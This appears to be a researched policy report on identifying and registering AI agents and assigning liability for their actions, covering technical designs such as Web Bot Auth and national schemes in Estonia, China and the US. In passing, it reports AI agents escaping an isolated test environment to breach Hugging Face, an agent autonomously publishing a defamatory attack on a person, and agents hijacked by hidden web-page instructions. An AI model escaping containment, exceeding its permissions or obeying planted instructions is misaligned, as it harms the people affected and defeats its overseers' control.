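An ID could also harm the people it identifies. Websites could record IDs to track users, as they already do with cookies, and an innocent user whose ID was stolen might struggle to prove that the system had failed. The paper therefore recommends only limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people. Under its proposal, agents without an ID could still use services, perhaps with a limit on how much they could do.

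Certificates could threaten privacy more than the number itself. To certify that nobody has hijacked an agent with hidden instructions, an auditor might have to read a record of everything the agent has done. A personal agent's history could cover its user's illnesses, travel and relationships, and an authoritarian government would find a central collection of such histories very useful. One alternative is to require detailed IDs only from the agents of businesses and public bodies. A private person's agent would show an account identifier, and only a court could order the release of the name behind it. This would protect ordinary users, but it would also give fraudsters a reason to pose as private individuals.

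### Linking the number to a legal person

An instance identifier may not lead to a named person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task, which it calls identity binding. Somebody first checks who a person or company is, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private until someone has a good reason to ask for it.

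A fraud against Spotify, one of the paper's examples, shows why the identity check is needed. The fraudster generated music with software and streamed it from fake accounts, earning millions of dollars. Numbering each account would not have prevented this, because the accounts already had separate identities. Spotify needed to know that the same person controlled them.

The paper also proposes certificates that make claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a human supervises it. Website certificates are a discouraging precedent. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Agent certificates could have the same problem if dishonest deployers have the most to gain from looking respectable.

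Existing technology can partly trace agents to their owners. A network address may help an investigator, but many people can share one, and it can change. Access tokens, the digital passes that let software use someone's account, can lead to the account holder. But each token normally works with one service, so it can't show that the same agent misbehaved on two websites. It also can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

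Adoption may be slow because an agent ID is only useful if other people's systems recognise it, whereas a company can benefit from a stop button even if nobody else has one. Websites also can't easily demand IDs from agents alone, because a lot of ordinary software without IDs visits them too.

### A credential that records permission

Authenticated delegation builds on access tokens, such as those used in OAuth. OAuth is the standard behind the screen where you choose whether to let, say, a scheduling app read your calendar. If you agree, the app gets a token that lets it read the calendar without needing your password.

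An ordinary token may identify the app but not the particular agent running inside it. Authenticated delegation adds that information:

1. The user logs in with a provider that already knows them, such as an employer or an email company.
2. The user chooses an agent and sets limits on what it may do, such as booking flights for up to $600 before Friday.
3. The provider issues a signed credential that names the user, the agent and those limits.
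4. The agent presents the credential to an airline. The airline checks the signature and refuses anything outside the limits.

Unlike a plain identifier, the credential shows whether the user allowed the agent to do what it did. If it permits a $500 flight but not a $5,000 one, the user will find it hard to deny having allowed the first, and the airline should refuse to book the second. The credential does not prove that the user wanted that particular flight. The name in it is also only as reliable as the provider's checks, and an email company may know its customer only by a made-up name.

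Delegation gets more complicated when agents pass tasks to other agents. An AI travel agent might use a booking agent, which then uses a payment agent. Unless each new credential records who granted it and can only narrow the limits set by the previous one, the airline may see that the payment agent has permission but be unable to tell whether that permission originally came from the traveller.

Some of the parts already exist. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, point to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, whose authorisation framework builds on OAuth. Agent2Agent, which Google started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is meant to help agents from different companies find and work with each other. Developers have also sent proposals to the IETF, the internet standards body, for tracking permission through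 a chain of agents. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that even if each company in a long chain can show which agent did what, nobody might accept responsibility for preventing the harm.

### Signing web requests

Web Bot Auth has a narrower aim. It lets a website check that automated requests come from the operator they claim to come from. A website would otherwise have to rely on the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy, or on its network address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method in a draft for the IETF:

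1. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request and adds three pieces of information. These are the signature itself, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address that leads to the directory.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
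4. If the signature is correct, the website can use the directory's address as the agent's identifier. It can then allow, limit or block all requests that carry it.

Using a web address as the identifier lets an operator change keys without losing its reputation. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one and removes the old one later. Websites still recognise the agent because its address hasn't changed.

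A correct signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major stress that this "says nothing about who operates the Agent". The signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that a user authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

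The minimum signature also covers only the address of the website, not the page or the contents of the request. Someone who captured a signed request could therefore reuse the signature on the same website, with different contents, until it expired. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. For an order, the agent should also sign the page address and a short code calculated from the contents, so that changing the quantity from one to 100 would make the signature check fail.

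If a thief steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from the directory and wait for websites to fetch the updated version, because the protocol has no way for the operator to warn them sooner. In one of the draft's examples, websites may keep a saved copy of the directory for a day, so the stolen key could keep working for that long.

Web Bot Auth deliberately does not identify the user. Its privacy guidance favours keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service over keys tied to an individual. It also does not cover whether one party has permission to act for another. In one example, Alice's agent fetches a page through a browser that another company runs, and both sign the request. The website can tell that the browser passed on a request with the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

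### Pseudonyms, profiles and optional checks

The August 2026 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues is meant to make an agent traceable to its principal without showing the principal's name to every website. It is an untested outline that came out of a two-day workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and elsewhere.

An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to a principal and issue pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. In login systems, "pairwise" means each website or company receives a different identifier for the same user. Two shops comparing records could not tell from the identifiers that they had dealt with the same person. The registry could still link both identifiers to the principal.

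The registry would also hold a profile of the agent. The standard contents would include:

- the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent
- the legal person the agent acts for
- what the agent may do, and who gave it permission
- anything else a particular industry needs, such as a short description of the agent's goal

A business dealing with an agent could choose to ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry about parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to needing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive information and release it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

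Under the proposal, companies could start using the system without a new law or public body. That would make it quicker to launch but leave gaps, because a business that skips the check could deal with an unregistered agent without knowing it. A reader replying on AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, objected that EU law already makes companies answerable for some agents. A company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the legal duties of its provider. The reader acknowledged that this rule covers only high-risk systems and doesn't help two agents identify each other.

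### One purchase, from order to court

Maria, a freelance designer, asks her agent to buy ten software licences for no more than $2,000. The shop emails the licence codes, so it doesn't need her postal address. This example shows how the purchase might work under the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues. They leave the technical proof to existing standards, so the example assumes that the agent has a private key and the registry holds the matching public key.

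1. The registry checks Maria's identity and records her as the agent's principal. In the agent's profile, it notes that she has authorised up to $2,000 for software this week.
2. The registry issues an identifier for the agent to use with this shop.
3. The agent places an order for $1,900. It includes the identifier and signs the whole order.
4. The shop might not bother with a check for a $20 font, but this order is large enough to justify one. It asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may spend this much on software. The registry confirms both and supplies the public key.
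5. The shop checks the signature, takes payment, sends the codes and keeps a copy of the signed order.

The shop knows that the agent has a registered principal, that the principal approved a purchase of this size, and that nobody has altered the order. It doesn't know Maria's name. It also doesn't know whether the agent has already spent the $2,000 in other shops, unless the registry keeps a running total.

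Three weeks later the payment is reversed, but someone has already used the codes. The shop asks the registry who the principal is, and the registry refuses to say without a court order. The shop takes the signed order for the codes to a court, which requires the registry to disclose the name. The registry looks up the identifier and names Maria, and the shop can now sue her. If the registry had closed down or was in a country that ignored the court's order, the shop would have nobody to sue, even though the signature was valid.

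Finding Maria does not settle whether she owes the money. She might say that a web page with hidden instructions had hijacked her agent. The order would still have a valid signature, because the agent did send it. The court would need the agent's logs to see what the agent had read and what Maria had told it to do.

The shop may not have needed the identifier in this case. If Maria paid by card, a court could get her name from her bank. The identifier would be more useful where no money changes hands. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, didn't buy anything from him, so there was no payment to trace.

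### The designs and the five steps

The table shows how each design would handle the five steps of a trace.

| Step | Instance IDs | Authenticated delegation | Web Bot Auth | Pseudonymous identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Codes for the system and the instance | Credential naming the user, the agent and its limits | Web address of the operator's key directory | Code that differs for each website or company |
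| Binding | Deployer's signature, tied to the instance's output | Login provider's signature | Operator's private key | Left to existing standards |
| Reading | Services and people the agent deals with | Services that accept the credential | Websites that check signatures | Businesses that choose to check |
| Registry | Deployer's logs | Login provider's accounts | None that vets operators | Third-party registry |
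| Making someone answer | Deployer first, then the user through the deployer's records | Account holder, if the name is real | Operator, if someone can find out who controls the address | Principal, through a court |

Web Bot Auth has the most fully specified binding but no registry of its own. A website's address may lead to a well-known company or to someone who registered it under a false name. Pseudonymous identifiers have the clearest route to a legal person but depend on a registry that doesn't exist yet.

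With all four designs, a victim who never deals with the agent directly may be unable to read its ID. A person who answers a scam call, for example, hears only a voice. The telephone company may have the agent's ID, but that helps the victim only if the company kept it. Drone broadcasts have the same weakness.

### What is in use in late 2026

Web Bot Auth shows the clearest signs of use. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents", which the network company recognises by their Web Bot Auth signatures. The company keeps a separate list of "verified bots" for services whose owner directs all the traffic. A scanner that uses Cloudflare's remote browser to inspect web pages qualifies as a verified bot, but the browser itself does not.

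Cloudflare's public bot directory makes a similar distinction. An entry can show the address of the bot's public keys and whether only the operator controls the bot or end users can too. If users can control it, an investigator knows they may have to find the user as well as the operator.

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 AI agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one of the 30 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. More agents may have started signing their requests since the end of 2025.

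*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026) tested seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents booked flights, shopped and posted in forums on a website built for the experiment. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven, which suggests that most leading agents could still visit a website without the site's owner noticing. The result doesn't show how many agents signed their requests, because a website can also detect agents in other ways. *FP-Agent* points out that signing is voluntary, so a malicious operator can leave the signature out.

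A more useful figure would be the share of all agent requests that carry a valid signature, but nobody appears to have published one. In their July 2026 report, Weiss and colleagues call verifiable self-identification by bots fundamental to a sustainable internet, but they don't say how common it is. Cloudflare is well placed to publish the figure, since more than 20% of the web sits behind its network. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells bot protection and one of its employees helped write the Web Bot Auth draft.

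### Work at the IETF and NIST

Meunier and Major's Web Bot Auth draft, last updated on 1 September 2026, is not yet a standard. The IETF's status page lists it as a working-group document, which means that a group of engineers has agreed to develop it. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an operator can state who it is, what its agent is for and how often the agent is likely to send requests. Because operators supply this information themselves, the file could help a website contact an honest operator but would not expose one that lied.

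Some of the drafts submitted to the IETF, which anyone can do, are more ambitious. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a network of registries that would give each agent a permanent identifier, keep an official record of it and issue credentials that others could check. Drake published the latest version on 27 October 2026 and labelled it experimental. A permanent identifier would make an agent easier to follow over several years, but it would also help websites build a profile of the agent's user, which pairwise identifiers are meant to prevent.

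Another IETF group is working on identity for programs that companies run across several cloud services. In a new version of its draft, announced in April (Sheffer, 2026), each program signs its requests with the help of an identity token. This could help a company work out which of its own programs sent a request, but an outsider would still need the company's cooperation to find out.

The US standards agency, NIST, has also concentrated on agents inside organisations. In February 2026 it published a concept paper for a possible demonstration project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Much was still undecided. NIST asked what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that information should be permanent or last only as long as a task. It also asked whether to tie an identity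 to particular hardware, software or an organisation, and how to issue and withdraw keys.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description. NIST had also asked the public how to secure AI agents more generally, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others supported unique credentials for agents, with limited permissions that companies could withdraw at machine speed. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so their support is not surprising. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but did not fully cover agents.

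By mid-November 2026, NIST had released a summary of the comments on its concept paper and was still inviting more. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the project as one that NIST is interested in exploring. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". The project is mainly for organisations that want to manage their own agents. Such work could give a company better records of what its agents did and who authorised them, which would help an investigator who had already found the company. It would be less help to someone like Shambaugh, who didn't know where to start looking.

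## Who would register AI agents, and who would answer for them?

In 2026 Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to register AI agents, China published a standard for identifying them, and a US senator introduced a bill to create a federal registry. The plans differ over whether the registry lists the agent, its user or the company that provides it.

### Estonia's agent codes

Every Estonian resident has a personal identification code, which they use with a digital ID to log in to public services and sign documents. In June, the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced similar codes for agents. An agent could act for a person, company or organisation within set limits, such as being allowed to view data but not prepare a payment, or to spend only up to a certain amount.

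According to Luukas Ilves, who used to run the Estonian government's digital services, the country's plan for AI agents extends its existing system for letting one person act on behalf of another. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), he writes that an agent would not become a legal person, and he rejects the suggestion in some foreign headlines that Estonia was giving agents legal rights.

Estonia's plan would originally have let people and companies register several agents, but by October the revised draft allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A shared register would link each code to a person so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their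 name.

The government allowed only 12 days for comments, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that adopting it could be dangerous.

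Cybernetica's main technical objection was that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. Arne Ansper, a manager at the company, said an agent would also need strong authentication and a signing method about as secure as an Estonian ID card. If users gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, the whole system could become less secure. Cybernetica developed the technology behind Smart-ID, one of Estonia's digital IDs, so it might profit from stricter requirements. But the objection is sound, because without authentication an agent code would be as easy to copy as a licence plate.

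*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but Parliament still has to pass it. A separate government project, RIA's *Reason Reserve*, is studying how public services could verify an agent's authority and keep its actions traceable. Until public services can do that, the code will be of limited use even to honest users.

Registration would be voluntary, so a person using an agent for fraud could choose not to register it. The closest vehicle equivalent is the registration number given to each recreational drone flyer in the US, which identifies the owner and covers all of their drones. Drone owners, however, have to register.

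### China's identity standard

China's market regulator published its first national standard for connecting AI agents on 26 June. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes its seven parts, including those on overall design, identity codes and the use of tools. The standard is meant to create a single identity framework for all agents. State television promoted it as a way for companies to build agents more cheaply and launch them sooner.

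In this scheme each agent has its own code, which most resembles the 24-bit address of an aircraft. Those addresses follow a common format so that equipment from different manufacturers can work together. An address can be traced to an owner only because national registries record who owns each aircraft, so an agent's code would need a similar record of who runs the agent. China may find this easier than most countries, since it already requires many online services to check their users' real names.

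Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended. Those covering how products connect are usually recommended, so companies can probably ignore this one unless a regulator or an important customer requires it.

### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill is mainly about competition. It would let consumers choose an agent to shop or manage their accounts on large online platforms, and stop the platforms from favouring their own agents. In return for access, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

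The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require providers to register, not individual agents, although Warner's press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes a registry of trusted AI agents. One provider may run thousands of agents. A person who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider and would have to register.

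The duty applies only to agents that use the special interfaces large platforms would have to open to them. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. An agent that visits only smaller websites would not need a registered provider. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill also does not deal with agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. An agent might therefore avoid the registry by using the same pages as a human customer.

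The user's authorisation links an agent to a person. The user must expressly allow the agent to act, within set limits, and must be able to withdraw that permission. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the FTC would write rules for verifying an agent's requests, and the standards agency NIST would choose or develop technical standards for checking an agent's identity, registration and permission.

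The FTC's registry would lead an investigator to the provider, who would then have to identify the user. The draft requires agents to keep records of what they do, but gives only the user the right to see them or have them deleted. A shop that the agent has defrauded would have neither right, and a dishonest user could have the most useful evidence erased. The shop's own records might still help, and the FTC could demand documents in an investigation.

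The FTC could also let providers register by declaring that they meet the requirements. The agency or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. If agents can start work in the meantime, a dishonest provider could operate for nearly six months before anybody checked its claims. Texas had a similar weakness when fraudsters registered as car dealers to issue temporary tags.

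The FTC could remove a provider that broke its duties, such as protecting users' data and acting in their interests. The provider's agents would then lose their right to use the special interfaces, and platforms could turn them away. Customers who had done nothing wrong would have to find another agent. The removed provider's software could still work on smaller websites. In serious cases, the FTC could also seek fines and would have to count each affected user as a separate violation.

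The closest vehicle equivalent is the declaration of compliance that drone manufacturers file with the FAA. It also identifies the supplier rather than the user, and customers suffer if the FAA stops accepting it.

Warner cited the breach of Hugging Face when introducing the bill, but the registry would probably not have helped to trace it. OpenAI was testing the agents, which had escaped from an environment meant to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. The agents weren't shopping on anyone's behalf, and they got in through security flaws, so they didn't need an official interface.

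The official record of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that it went to the Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

| | Estonia | China | US (AI AGENT Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what gets registered | A user's agent, through a code linked to the user | The agent | The provider, including people who run their own agents |
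| Compulsory? | No | Probably not | Only for access to large platforms' special interfaces |
| Closest vehicle system | Recreational drone flyer's number | 24-bit aircraft address | Drone manufacturer's declaration of compliance |
| Status in early December 2026 | Approved by the cabinet but not yet law | Published standard | Bill in committee |

### When a user is bound by an agent's deal

A registry can identify a person, but other laws decide whether that person is liable. With cars this is relatively simple, because the owner usually drives the car or chooses who does. The user of an AI agent chooses a goal but may know little about how the agent will pursue it. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected.

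Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that already lets software, which it calls "electronic agents", form contracts even if no human reviewed what the software did. Its drafters had much simpler programs than AI agents in mind, such as an ordering system that buys more stock when supplies run low. Someone who sets up such a system can predict what it will buy.

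The law on human agents is another starting point. If you ask someone to buy a car for you, you are bound by a purchase you authorised. You may also be bound by one you did not authorise, if you gave the seller good reason to think you had. Suppose you tell a dealer that your assistant handles all your purchases, but privately set the assistant a limit of $20,000. If the assistant agrees to pay $25,000, you may have to honour the deal.

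A court could reason the same way about an AI agent. A user who gave an airline a signed credential with a $600 limit would have a good argument against paying for a $5,000 ticket, and a stronger one than a user who had set no limit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the AI AGENT Act does not settle when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its instructions. The June draft instead creates a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

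### When an agent harms a stranger

Someone harmed by an AI agent they never agreed to deal with can't rely on a contract. If an employee carelessly injures a stranger while working, the employer generally has to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Applying that rule to AI agents would make compensation much easier to get. But the law on agents and employees assumes that both sides are legal persons, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

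Suppose a letting company's AI agent deletes a photographer's work while tidying a shared folder. If the court treats the agent like an employee, the photographer has to show that it did something a careful worker would not have done. If the court treats it as a tool, the photographer probably has to show that the company was careless, for instance by giving the agent too much access or ignoring its earlier mistakes. A company that had tested the agent and supervised it reasonably might then owe nothing.

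Noam Kolt, a law professor who also co-wrote the proposal for instance IDs, compares AI agents with human agents in *Governing AI Agents*. Anyone who delegates a task to either faces similar problems. The agent knows things the person delegating doesn't, has to use its own judgement, and may not act in that person's interests. People normally deal with these problems by paying for good work, monitoring the agent and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly for AI agents, which make decisions that are hard to interpret and act too fast and in too many places for people to follow.

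Fining a program that owns nothing makes little sense, so any penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change how the agent works. Kolt argues for clear liability rules and for ways to make agents' actions visible. An identifier would provide some of that visibility.

Companies have occasionally tried to blame their software. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that they could claim a discount after travelling. In 2024 the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

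California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame.

California has banned the defence that an AI agent acted on its own, but defendants may sometimes still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Much will depend on how courts separate the banned defence from those still allowed. Unforeseeability should get harder to argue as more companies publish reports of agents misbehaving. After the breach of Hugging Face, for example, a developer would struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen an agent escaping from a test.

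Scott Shambaugh's case shows why identifying an agent's operator may not be enough to hold them liable. If he could identify the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, he could sue for defamation, but US law would generally require him to prove that the operator was at fault. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely written the attack without direction, so he might have to argue that the operator was careless in letting it publish unsupervised, or in keeping it running for six days afterwards.

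### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability, a manufacturer has to pay if its defective product injures someone, even if it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software is a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

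The directive also deals with companies that are hard to find. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If the victim can't identify any of them, they can ask the distributor, which has a month to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so becomes liable. This gives distributors a stronger incentive to answer than vehicle keepers have in Britain, where a keeper who doesn't name the driver is punished for that failure and not for the original offence.

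If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that deleted an agent's logs might therefore weaken its own defence.

These rules would not have helped most of the victims described so far. They let individuals claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss or damage to reputation. Hugging Face could not use the directive because it is a company. Free open-source software is also exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of business, which would protect many volunteers who write agent software. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

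Lawmakers could fill the gap by making whoever runs an agent pay the victim first, and letting them recover the money from a developer or provider that was at fault. Victims would then know whom to claim against, much as police in New York know to fine the owner of a car that runs a red light. The rule would be hard on a user who had bought a reputable product and given it sensible instructions, though insurance could spread the cost.

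Whoever runs an agent should have to pay first, whether or not the agent is registered. If only registered users had to, a voluntary scheme such as Estonia's would discourage the people it needs to attract. Britain avoids this problem with cars because drivers need insurance whether or not they have registered their car correctly.

### Companies run by agents

A registry could contain an accurate name and still not lead to anyone who can answer for an agent. In July 2026 Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed a new kind of company, an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), whose daily business an AI agent would run. The company could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). A proposal in Argentina would also allow companies run by agents.

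Delaware would test the idea in a supervised programme, and each company would have a single human or corporate member. John Nay, who co-wrote the plan, runs Norm Ai, the company building the system, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. The case for supervision does not depend on that interest. In a 2023 article he co-wrote in *Science*, Nay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from running a company. If he is right, a programme that regulators can watch may be safer than leaving people to set up such companies by themselves.

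The main risk is that the company can't pay for the harm its agent causes. Suppose an agent is likely to earn its owner $50,000 but has a one in ten chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so an owner who would have to pay for all the harm has good reason not to run the agent. Now suppose the owner puts the agent in a company that will have only $20,000 when the victims sue. The owner normally can't lose more than the company has, so the expected cost falls to $2,000 and running the agent looks very profitable. If the harm occurs, the victims recover 2% of their losses.

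Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it applies to ordinary companies too. But a human director may worry about losing their job, reputation or freedom, and a court can't threaten an AI agent with any of these losses. The shell companies on the US aircraft register are usually easier to deal with in this respect, because people make their decisions, even if those people are hard to find.

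The member requirement helps only if it leads to a human. If a company can be a member, one AI-run company might own another, unless Delaware forbids it. An investigator could then follow the chain through several accurate registry entries without reaching anyone who had decided what the agents should do. The pseudonymous identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose would have the same problem, because they lead to a legal person, and an AI-run company would count as one.

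A registry could still make such companies more accountable by listing only those that had insurance and named a human who could receive court papers and shut down the agent. The insurer would then have a reason to ask what the agent did and how well it was supervised. Delaware could also dissolve a company and have its assets distributed to its creditors, because a company exists only through legal recognition. A vehicle registry has no such power over a car, which still exists after it loses its plates. The agent's software would survive the company's dissolution, though, and anyone with a copy could start again under another company's name.

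## What happens to an identifier when software can be copied?

A car can only be in one place at a time, and a second car costs about as much as the first. An AI agent is a set of files, so anyone who can read the files can copy it in seconds, along with any private key stored beside them. The copy can then sign messages exactly as the original does. The computing needed to run the copy costs money, but the deployer may get the bill if the files include passwords for its accounts.

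A copied agent is harder to expose than a car with cloned plates. Police who stop the car can check the plate against the vehicle identification number stamped into the body. An agent has no equivalent number, because copying its files also copies every identifying detail in them.

### Which changes should end an identifier?

Agents can also change in ways that cars can't. A deployer can give an agent a new model, split it into separate versions (forking) or merge it with another agent, all under the old name. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work despite these changes, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

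Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as its identity record, memory and own code, and treat the model, server and chat app as replaceable. In one of their trials, an agent moved to another server, switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude and changed chat apps, but kept its memory and the record of its past tasks. By their definition it was still the same agent, though they don't claim that it behaved the same way. *SoulAuth* (2026), another proposed design, similarly argues that an agent's credentials, login session and surrounding software shouldn't serve as its lasting identity, because they can all change.

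For tracing purposes, an agent can keep its identifier after a change as long as the identifier still leads to whoever is responsible for the agent and to the right records. The table applies this test.

| Change | Keep the old identifier? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, or move to another server | Yes | Nothing new |
| New model or standing instructions | Yes | The new version and the date |
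| More copies for the same deployer | Yes, for the group | A separate number for each copy |
| Fork that someone else takes over | Only for the original | A new identifier for the fork, linked to its parent |
| Merger of two agents | No | A new identifier, both parents, and who answers for the result |

A change of model is the hardest case. Suppose a shop has dealt with an agent for a year when the deployer switches it to a cheaper model. The identifier still leads an injured customer to the same deployer, but the shop's experience is now a poor guide to how the agent will behave. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, lists model replacement as a threat for this reason, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a similar attack in which an agent runs an altered model. If the registry recorded the date of every model change, the shop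 could notice the switch, and an investigator could find out which model was running on a particular day.

If a forked agent kept its parent's identifier, complaints about the fork would go to the wrong owner. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a new identity and new keys for every cloned, forked or recombined agent. That seems right when a copy gets a new owner, but excessive when a company starts 1,000 copies for an afternoon's work. The company could keep one registered identifier and number the copies itself.

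A different problem arises when two firms merge their agents. If the merged agent defames somebody, each firm can blame the part the other contributed. A registry could prevent this by refusing to issue the merged agent an identifier until one firm accepts responsibility for it.

### Why the test for cloned plates fails

If cameras in London and Newcastle read the same plate ten minutes apart, one of the cars probably has a cloned plate. The same test would raise false alarms about almost every large deployer of AI agents, because a company may run thousands of instances under one identifier in several countries at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different places.

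The test can work again if the deployer allows only one active copy of an agent at a time. Zhao and Zhao propose a counter that goes up whenever the agent moves. Suppose an agent leaves one server with the counter at 7 and starts on another at 8. A request that still carries 7 must come from the old copy, and a service that checks the counter can reject it.

The counter in Zhao and Zhao's system catches old copies that an honest owner forgot to shut down, but it is much weaker against a thief. Slack and Telegram, for example, don't check the counter, so a stolen copy with working passwords could still post messages there. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that stopping such a copy requires outside action, such as cancelling its credentials.

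### One stolen instance among 10,000

Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of a shopping agent, all of which sign their requests with the same private key, and a thief takes control of one. Each instance sends about 100 requests an hour, so websites receive about a million signed requests an hour, of which about 100 come from the thief. Every request has the same identifier and a valid signature.

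The websites can't reliably identify the thief's requests by looking for odd behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, notes that the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time, so its behaviour can't serve as proof of identity. If the thief has moved the instance to another computer, an unfamiliar network address may reveal the theft. The company could also check a website's log for requests missing from its own records. Neither check works if the thief controls the instance on the company's own servers, because its requests then come from the usual address and appear in the company's records.

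The company can revoke the key so that websites stop accepting it. This blocks the thief, but it also blocks the other 9,999 instances until the company gives them a new key. Websites that have saved the company's public keys may also keep accepting the old one for a while. By contrast, when a British driver reports a cloned plate, replacing the number affects only one car.

If every instance had its own key, the log would show which key signed each request, and the company could revoke one key and leave the other 9,999 instances running. Chan and colleagues compare instance identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let the system restrict one program without affecting the rest. But separate keys don't help to find the stolen instance, because someone still has to notice the harm and report the identifier.

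### One person with thousands of identifiers

Copying lets many programs share one identifier. The opposite can happen when registration is open, because one person can collect thousands of identifiers and appear to be a crowd. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term introduced in Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. The paper is about networks that protect a file by storing copies on several computers. If all the computers secretly belong to one attacker, the extra copies give no protection.

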